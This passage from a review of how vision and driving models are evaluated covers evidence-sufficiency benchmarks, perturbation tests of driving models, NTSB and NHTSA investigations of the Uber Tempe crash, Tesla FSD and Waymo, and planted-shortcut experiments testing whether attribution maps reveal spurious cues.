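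A correct answer may also rest on evidence that doesn't support it. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, 2026) tests models on pairs of questions about the same fact. One question in each pair has enough visual evidence to answer, and the other doesn't, so the model should decline it. The best model without special training correctly answered 67.31% of the questions that had enough evidence. It answered and declined appropriately, and pointed to all the relevant evidence, in only 21.55% of the pairs.

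#### Models that plan the car's path

A vision-language-action model outputs a path for the car. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested one such research model, Impromptu-VLA, whose input is a front camera image and a text that gives the car's state and its last three seconds of motion. They replaced the image with noise, removed it altogether, blurred it, deleted up to 90% of the pieces into which the model divides it, or shuffled those pieces. For each change they computed the relative difference in performance:

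D = (score with the altered image − score with the original image) / |score with the original image|

A D near zero means the model hardly needed what the change destroyed. Some kinds of damage made little difference, while others seriously affected safety. The result also depended on the type of test. One type compares the predicted path with the path a human drove in a recording. The other runs the model in a simulator, where its actions determine what happens next, and repeats each dangerous scenario for a total of 30 runs.

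The recorded test is easier to pass without vision, because a car that has gone straight for three seconds will usually keep going straight. The brake-light example has the same weakness. Other researchers have found that models given only the car's own motion and navigation instructions can score competitively on such tests.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, examined whether it helps to make a model reason in words first. They trained open research models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. Some of the models first had to write what would have happened if the cause of the accident had been absent. The researchers then removed from the video either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a piece of background, and counted how often the decision changed:

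| Removed from the video | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B with written reasoning | VideoLLaMA2 7B | VideoLLaMA2 7B with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% | 43.4% | 50.8% |
| Irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| Background | 45.8% | 51.9% | 41.4% | 51.3% |

People who did the same task changed their decisions mainly when the cause was removed, while the models changed theirs about equally often whatever was removed. The models' frequent changes when background was removed suggest that their decisions were unstable in general, and perhaps that the edits themselves affected the models.

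Oh and Lee also computed attribution maps for the words the models produced. The highlighted regions overlapped poorly with the objects that caused the accidents, and the written reasoning hardly changed them. But it made the models more cautious. On ordinary videos without an accident, three versions of Qwen2.5-VL wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 12% to 25% of cases without the reasoning step and in 61% to 69% with it.

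On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, Oh and Lee compared models trained with and without written reasoning on 2,286 cases in which the human driver had moved at least 0.3 metres sideways. The model with reasoning predicted such a movement in 6.0% of the cases, and the model without it did so in 17.9%. Most drives in the collection go straight, so a model that rarely turns can still have a low average error.

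Oh and Lee caution that their findings may not apply to closed or specialised models, because some of their measurements need the network's internal probabilities. The removal test needs only the model's decisions, so outside researchers could run it on a company's driving software if the company let them feed it edited video.

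## Crash and defect investigations of vehicles on public roads

Crash investigators work from one event, the data that the vehicle recorded, and the documents that the company provides, whereas a researcher can delete a car from a test image and run the model again. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs individual accidents and makes recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and acts against defects. All the systems in this section were deployed in vehicles on public roads.

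### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where the object would go. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, includes a timeline of these outputs:

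| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
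| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the employee could take over. After that second, avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The employee, who had been streaming a video on her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

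Uber's software capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s) needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software therefore needed a correct prediction at least 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time, but at that point it was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

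#### What depended on the crosswalk

Press accounts differ on what role the missing crosswalk played. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. This wording probably comes from an earlier NTSB factual report, the *Vehicle Automation Report*, in which investigators wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The final report repeats the sentence almost unchanged.

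Both reports describe a design that does not fit that reading. After labelling an object, the software usually assigned it a goal, an assumption about where such an object normally goes. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of following the lane. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk received no goal, but the software could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The software could therefore label somebody as a pedestrian without a crosswalk nearby, and the crosswalk affected the predicted path rather than the label. In its analysis, the NTSB states that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking.

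Even that rule may have had no direct effect in Tempe, because it applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians, and the software never gave Herzberg that label. Two other rules had a clearer effect. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it, and it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. It therefore treated Herzberg as a new object after each change, although she had been moving across the road the whole time. The NTSB lists the missing jaywalking goal, the failure to identify her and the discarded history as the three reasons for the wrong prediction.

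The NTSB did not establish why the software never chose "pedestrian". The bicycle is an obvious possible cause, since Hoyer and colleagues found that a research network was more likely to label a person a rider when a bicycle was nearby. But their network used camera images, whereas in the NTSB's timeline the first label came from radar and all the later ones from lidar. Herzberg became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, so an attribution map of the camera images could have shown nothing about her for most of the timeline.

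#### How investigators found the rules, and what Uber changed

The crosswalk and lane rules relied on context, but neither was a shortcut, because engineers had written them into the software rather than a network learning them from training data. Investigators could therefore find the rules by asking how the software worked. They built the timeline from logged labels and paths and a playback of the sensor data, all supplied by Uber. An attribution map of the classifier would not have revealed either rule, since both took effect after the software had chosen a label.

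Uber also had reason to expect people to cross between intersections. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people who did so, and their training covered jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this risk, but it gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

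When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road anywhere, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's label. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even if that would only make a collision less severe. Uber also stopped disabling Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

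Uber ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. The simulation supports the changes as a whole, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed or why the new version recognised a pedestrian where the old one had not.

### Tesla's driver assistance

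Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, brakes and changes lanes but requires the driver to supervise it constantly. NHTSA has two open investigations into FSD. The agency usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, based on owners' complaints, press reports and crash reports that companies must file, and can upgrade it to an engineering analysis. Neither investigation has yet produced a published attribution analysis.

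#### Red lights and wrong-way driving

The first investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, when the investigation began in October 2025. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and collided with another vehicle. Other reports described cars that entered oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane.

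Several red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. The repeated failures suggest that something about the location contributed, possibly a signal meant for another lane, an error in the map data or the angle of the sun, but NHTSA does not name a cause. Some cars had stopped completely before entering the intersection on red, so the system could have misidentified the signal, or identified it correctly and responded wrongly.

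In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how FSD classified each signal, sign and lane marking, whether the classification was right, whether it conflicted with the map data, and what the car planned to do. Good answers would separate perception errors from planning errors, but they would not show what in the image led to a wrong classification. NHTSA did not ask for attribution maps.

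#### Poor visibility and unexpected braking

NHTSA opened its visibility investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, and had identified nine by March 2026, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), glare and airborne obscurants such as dust can severely degrade the performance of FSD, which relies only on cameras. The system often failed to detect that its view was poor, or warned the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

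Glare and dust are visual causes, but the evidence does not show a shortcut, since they can remove the information the network needs. NHTSA (2026) opened the engineering analysis mainly to assess whether FSD can detect that its view has degraded and alert the driver in time to respond, which is a narrower question than why FSD missed the vehicles.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, comes closer to an audit of training data than anything else in these files. It covers two of Tesla's programs for detecting poor visibility. NHTSA asked for the size of their training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the counts of correct and false alarms, and ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition. It also requested annotated crash videos and drawings of the path FSD had planned. With this data, an engineer could check whether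 the training sets included enough examples of glare. To find a shortcut, the engineer would also need to know what else the examples had in common, such as whether most of the fog images came from the same road.

In the same letter, NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections in poor visibility, and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real hazards. Uber had faced the same trade-off when it delayed emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The letter mentions unexpected braking only in NHTSA's questions, and it contains no count of braking incidents or evidence of what triggered them.

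### Robotaxis

#### Tesla and school zones

In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), opened on 9 October, covers about 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner provided three video links as evidence, and NHTSA had no reports of crashes or injuries. NHTSA is so far only deciding whether to grant the petition, although news coverage, including Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), described this as a probe.

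A video can show how fast a car was going and whether the school-zone lights were flashing, but not whether the car missed the sign, relied on an outdated speed limit in its map, or recognised the limit and exceeded it anyway. NHTSA has not stated a cause, and the petition includes no attribution analysis.

#### Waymo, school buses and gates

Media reports prompted NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an investigation of about 2,000 driverless taxis. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles by updating their software. According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would drive on before the bus had turned off its red lights or withdrawn its stop arm.

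These cars had begun to respond to the bus, so they probably did not simply fail to detect it. Waymo also says it designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles. If that feature made the cars move off, the fault would resemble Uber's rules more than a learned shortcut, but Waymo's description of the defect is not enough to confirm this. The description includes no misleading visual cue and no attribution analysis.

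The incidents continued after the update. The NTSB, which is investigating cases in Austin, Texas, found that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car asked a remote worker whether a school bus had active signals, and the worker answered "No", so at least part of that failure was human. On 25 March, another Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Austin incidents.

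Waymo issued an earlier recall in May 2025 after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, it attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object "or" how it responded to the detection, so the cars may not have had a vision problem.

### What logs can establish

Uber's software handled labelling, path prediction and braking as separate steps and recorded the result of each, so investigators could tell from the Tempe timeline which step failed and when. A network that steers directly from the camera image, like NVIDIA's PilotNet, may not produce a label to log.

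NHTSA's counts show that a failure happened more than once, but they don't give a rate. A driver who brakes in time at a red light may never file a complaint. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. To calculate a rate, NHTSA also needs the distance driven with FSD on, which it asked Tesla to report by month.

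Even a perfect log would not show which part of the image drove a decision. Suppose Tesla's records showed that FSD had classified a red light in Joppa as green. The network might have responded to a neighbouring signal, a reflection, or the movement of other cars. An engineer could use an attribution map of that moment to find a suspected cue, then remove it from the recording and rerun the same software. Uber's simulation instead kept the recording and changed the software. The engineer would also need recordings of cars that stopped correctly at the same intersection, because a cue present in every failure may be just as common in the successes.

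NHTSA asked Tesla for all its tests and analyses related to the red-light problem, including the methods used. That request should cover any attribution analysis Tesla had run. Companies can ask the agency to keep such material confidential, so the lack of a published analysis doesn't show that Tesla never ran one.

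## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

When an attribution map highlights an unexpected region, either the model relies on that region or the map is wrong. The maps alone could not settle the disagreement over COVID-Net, because nobody knew independently what the networks relied on.

Researchers can know which shortcut a model uses by training it to use one. They add an artificial cue to the training images of one class, check that adding the cue to a new image changes the trained model's prediction, and then see whether the attribution map highlights the cue. Hoyer's team tested grid saliency this way, using textures behind handwritten digits. A cruder test is to erase what a network has learned, which should completely change a good map.

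### Randomising the weights

A network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the image, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that barely changes can't reflect what the network learned.

The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the image, which gives cleaner-looking pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and so did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Both sets of maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks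 sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. It multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between each pixel and a black image. For a white digit on a black background, that difference is zero everywhere except on the digit, so the map can only highlight the digit, whatever the weights are. The researchers used rank correlation to compare the maps before and after randomising the weights. The maps remained similar when they ignored the sign of each value, but when they kept the sign, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The weights therefore affected the map mostly by changing whether a pixel counted for or against the class, which displays of absolute values hide.

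The team also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their Integrated Gradients maps still traced the outline of the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

Later studies make the ranking of methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. Its tests used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, because their maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from the maps of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the original finding that methods with unmodified gradients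 respond to randomised weights. In *Signal or noise?*, which tested networks that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), the correlation fell to nearly zero for most methods. It fell only part of the way for guided backpropagation and the plain gradient map, although the plain gradient map had passed in 2018.

Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it marks the right place.

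### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test of whether attribution maps mark the right place, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays and has to decide whether a hospital should use it, without knowing that the model relies on a hospital tag.

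One study used three image collections: 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, each labelled with one of five stages of bone development; 5,778 training X-rays of knees, each labelled with one of five grades of arthritis; and photographs of ten breeds of dog. The researchers planted three cues, one at a time: a small tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty.

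A network may not use a planted cue, so the team measured how much it depended on the cue. They took images that the network had put in another class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. If more than 85% switched, they considered the model reliant on the shortcut. They called a model clean if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and every class.

#### Scores when the cue is in the image

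If a model relies on the tag, its ideal map marks only the tag. The team compared real maps with this ideal using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They also compared clean models' maps of the same tagged images with the ideal. A clean model ignores the tag, so its map should look nothing like the ideal.

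| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, clean model | Knees, model relies on tag | Knees, clean model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

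Taken alone, the columns for models that rely on the tag look fairly encouraging, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can confirm a visible cue that the user already suspects. But the largest gap between these models and the clean ones, which ignore the tag, is only 0.21. Most gaps are much smaller, and for gradient maps of dogs the clean model scores higher. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in a map would therefore have little basis for telling whether the model relied on it.

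Guided backpropagation did best at marking the tag, although it had failed the weight test four years earlier. Both results probably occurred because the method marks sharp edges, such as those of a printed tag, whether or not the model uses them. This would also explain why it had the highest false-alarm scores on clean models in all three collections.

For the blurred background, no method's similarity to the ideal exceeded 0.35 in any collection, even though the ideal was the exact region that the team had blurred. This is the most important result for diffuse cues, because a different scanner or a slightly out-of-focus camera would produce a similar effect.

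#### Scores when nobody knows the cue

A user who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only images without it. The team therefore also compared the maps of a model that relies on the tag with those of a clean model, using images without the tag. If the maps were very similar, the user could not detect the shortcut from them.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here, but their scores support this less clearly than their summary suggests. Only guided backpropagation had fairly high similarities, from 0.64 to 0.75. The other three methods ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by the team's scale, so the maps of the two models did differ. The score doesn't measure whether the difference would mean something to a viewer. The maps of two clean models trained from different random weights might differ just as much. An engineer with one finished model also has no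 clean version to compare it with.

The study also tested two alternatives to attribution maps. In concept activation, the user collects example images of a concept, such as "tag" or "wrist", and a program measures how strongly the class score depends on that concept inside the network. The method detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. But the scores for ordinary anatomical concepts did not reveal the tag. An automatic version, which cuts images into pieces and uses the pieces as concepts, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

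The other alternative ranks the training images by their influence on one prediction. A common check is whether the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the image being classified. Models that relied on a shortcut did better on this check, because the cue links the images of its class. A user who relied on the check would have trusted the defective models more.

#### The test with 200 people

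Similarity scores are a poor stand-in for a person's judgement, so the team recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves. Each judged models that recognise dog breeds and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether to recommend them for use. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group that the model might depend on an irrelevant signal and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

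| What participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led participants to reject the shortcut models conclusively. With a warning, only participants who used concept activation did. Participants with SmoothGrad maps rated the shortcut models 3, the middle of the scale and one point lower than those who saw predictions alone. The maps may have caused some unease, but that rating would not have stopped anyone from using the model.

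This is the strongest part of the study's case against using attribution maps to discover shortcuts, because it does not depend on the method used to score the similarity of two pictures. Its main limitation is that participants judged photographs of dogs. Someone who reads X-rays every day might react differently to a highlighted hospital tag.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the measures have no natural zero and need different similarity functions for different kinds of explanation, so nobody can compare a score for a heatmap with a score for a list of training images.

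In a toy demonstration of the problem, the task was to tell a heart from an oval, with a stripe as the planted cue. One set of invented heatmaps was perfect by construction, and another was random noise. On the known-cue score, the perfect maps got 1.000 and the noise got 0.965. On the false-alarm score, the perfect maps got 0.990 and the noise got 0.996. Without a baseline, a reader could easily mistake the noise for a good method.

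Their replacement measures how well a classifier can tell, from a single explanation, whether a network was trained with a planted shortcut. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the other 30 of each. Its accuracy is the explanation method's score, and 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing, means the explanations are useless for this purpose.

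The idea comes from information theory. If S is the distribution of explanations from networks with the shortcut and C the distribution from clean ones, the average error (in bits) of the best possible classifier is

loss = 1 − D(S, C)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Identical distributions leave the classifier with a loss of 1 bit, the same as tossing a coin. Real classifiers rarely came close enough to the best possible one for the formula to hold, so the team used accuracy instead.

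The experiments tested Integrated Gradients on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The planted cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and faint noise over the whole image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on all images and on the hardest group, which contains neither the cue nor the class it was paired with.

| Planted cue | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, hardest group | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, hardest group |
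|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On the 3D shapes, a heatmap of an image without the cue was enough to identify the defective networks almost every time, even when the cue was diffuse. The researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would have let a person identify the networks.

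Cardozo and colleagues are right about the similarity scores, and their result shows that the maps hold more information than the 2022 study's measures suggested. But it does not show that maps can reveal an unknown shortcut in practice. Each cue had its own classifier, trained on 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted into defective and clean. An auditor who could supply those examples would already know what to look for. The classifiers may also be detecting a side effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on the cue. The experiment also used simple shapes on plain backgrounds, which are very different from chest X-rays. Their reply does not overturn the result of the test with 200 people, which measured whether a person can see the problem.

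### Three planted cues in chest X-rays

The four attribution methods in the 2022 study all use gradients. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested a wider range of methods on networks trained to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added one of three cues to X-rays of patients with the condition: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the machine can cause, or a slanting dark area across the lower part of the image. For each cue, they trained networks with the cue on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the positive images. The cue appeared in the same proportion of positive test images, so the AUC rose with that proportion and came close to 1 at 100%.

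Each method received two scores. The first, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest values in the map. If a tag covers 500 pixels and 400 of them are in the top 10%, the score is 0.8, while a random map would average 0.1. The second score is the correlation between the maps of the same X-ray with and without the cue, which should be low if the cue changes the model's answer.

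Two methods came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low correlation:

- SHAP did extremely well with the tag but struggled with the vertical lines. The researchers' explanation is that a tag is small enough to fit inside one of the regions that SHAP switches on and off.
- Attri-Net is a classifier that first draws a map for each disease and then computes its prediction from the map with a simple formula. It had the best balance across the three cues and was the only method whose maps marked the vertical lines in a way that people could interpret.

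Guided backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training images contained the cue, and the gradient-based methods did poorly overall, which agrees with the 2022 study. The researchers therefore recommend SHAP for checking an existing network.

Some details limit how far the recommendation goes. Confounder sensitivity does not penalise a map for marking other places too, so a map can score 1 and still highlight many irrelevant regions. The team also scored only images whose prediction flipped when they added or removed the cue. That makes sense in an experiment, but an auditor would need to know the cue already to select those images. This selection also complicates the comparison with clean networks, for which the team expected a sensitivity of zero. If adding a dark area flips a clean network's prediction, perhaps because it hides part of the heart, an accurate map should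 mark that area.

SHAP can also raise false alarms. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, trained models normally and then added a distractor to the test images only, for example a bright pixel in the top left corner of every image of one class. The models could not have learned the connection, yet several methods, including SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple formula to the model's predictions on altered copies of an image), shifted attribution towards the pixel. The experiment assumes that the new pixel leaves the model's predictions unchanged. However, a network can react to features absent from its training data, so part of that attribution may be correct.

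### Agreement with radiologists

Hospitals can't plant shortcuts in the products they buy, and many evaluations of medical attribution maps use an expert's outline of the disease as a more convenient standard. In the best-known example, which The Decoder covered, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, including enlarged hearts and medical devices. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings so that the researchers could measure how much experts disagree. The researchers then compared seven attribution methods with the first two radiologists' outlines.

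Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven. Its overlap with the outlines was still 24% lower on average than the three radiologists', and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often than the points they chose. It did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), though, it overlapped with the outlines more than the radiologists did.

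Those figures are useful to a doctor who wants the map to point at the disease, but they don't measure whether the map is faithful to the model. Suppose a pneumonia model relies on a metal marker. A faithful map would light up on the marker and score zero against the radiologist's outline of the lung. A map that always lit up the middle of the chest would score much better and hide the fault. A low score could come from a faithful map of a bad model or a bad map of a good one, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell which.

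One of the ten findings, "support devices", is relevant to shortcuts because it includes chest drains, pacemakers and catheters. The network's task here was to detect the kind of object that acts as a shortcut in other models. It did this very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.5% of the images. The network may have inferred the device partly from other signs that a patient was seriously ill. If it did use the devices themselves, Grad-CAM often failed to show it, and the same would probably happen when a drain is the shortcut in a pneumothorax model.

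### Maps that follow whatever stands out

The false alarms on clean models suggest that an attribution map might highlight a tag simply because it is conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of conspicuousness from that of learning. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with the watermark on half of each, and one with no watermark.

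The watermark was a real shortcut in the first version. A program that looked only for the watermark would have an AUC of (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80, by the formula for the hospital cue in Zech's data. The network trained on this version had an AUC of 0.92 on test images of the same kind, 0.86 on images without watermarks, and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The network trained on the evenly watermarked images scored about 0.89 on all three test sets, so it had evidently learned to ignore the mark.

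A method that reveals what a network has learned should therefore mark the watermark much more strongly for the first network than for the second. The team computed maps with five methods and divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. A value of 1 means nothing special. With a watermark in the test image, the ratio was about 2, whichever way they had trained the network. Without one, it was about 1. They then calculated how much of the variation in this ratio came from each factor, comparing the first two networks:

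| Method | Explained by whether the test image has a watermark | Explained by whether the watermark predicted the label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Training had a statistically significant effect on the maps from every method, but the effect was far too small for a person to notice. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced a similar pattern.

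The attribution maps assigned the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks. Some of this importance may reflect a real effect on the predictions, since these networks' AUC fell from 0.90 on images without watermarks to 0.85 on images where the watermark followed the label. The comparison between the first two networks is therefore cleaner evidence.

The researchers also reversed the stored brightness values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures held the same information and the retrained networks were just as accurate. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there than when it was not. These methods depend heavily on the stored value of each pixel, much as Integrated Gradients, applied to a digit on a black background, can only highlight pixels that are not zero. In a second experiment,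 they used overall brightness as a diffuse cue, darkening half of the animal photographs and lightening half of the vehicle photographs. The network's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer followed the label. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images and less in darker ones, no matter how the network was trained.

#### What this means for earlier successes

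In the most famous success of attribution maps, researchers using LRP noticed in 2019 that the map of a horse photograph highlighted a photographer's mark, and they found that the mark appeared mainly in horse pictures. Clark and colleagues used LRP with the same settings and found that it highlighted a watermark whether or not the mark was related to the label. The horse classifier may well have relied on the mark, but the map would probably have looked much the same if it hadn't. The map alone was therefore not enough to identify the shortcut, and the researchers also needed to check which pictures had the mark.

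The same caution applies to localised cues in medicine. Blue ink beside a mole and lettering on an X-ray both stand out, so a heatmap that marks them is weak evidence that the model uses them. In the Heidelberg ink study and DeGrave's COVID-19 audit, the main evidence came from paired or edited images, so both findings hold without the maps. A paper that offers only a heatmap over a marker has much weaker evidence. Benchmarks that plant a bright tag have a similar weakness, because a method can score well on them just by marking whatever is prominent.

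The experiment used one common type of network with the methods' default settings, and it did not include Grad-CAM, occlusion or the version of SHAP that did well in the X-ray study. Those methods may depend less on raw pixel values, but nobody has yet tested them with the same comparison, so the same doubt still applies to their results on planted tags.

### A cue that is missing from the image

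An attribution map can only highlight what is in the image, so it cannot mark a missing cue. If a model has learned to rely on that cue, its absence can still cause a wrong answer.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and left the test images unchanged. The network learned to associate sheep with the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. From this map, an engineer would have concluded that the network was focusing on the right animal but confusing it with a cow, and might have collected more pictures of sheep.

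Clark's experiment measured the same problem. The watermark was always in the same place, so for the first network its presence was evidence for "dog" and its absence was evidence for "cat". A faithful map should have marked that spot in both cases, but when the watermark was absent, the attribution methods gave the spot only average importance.

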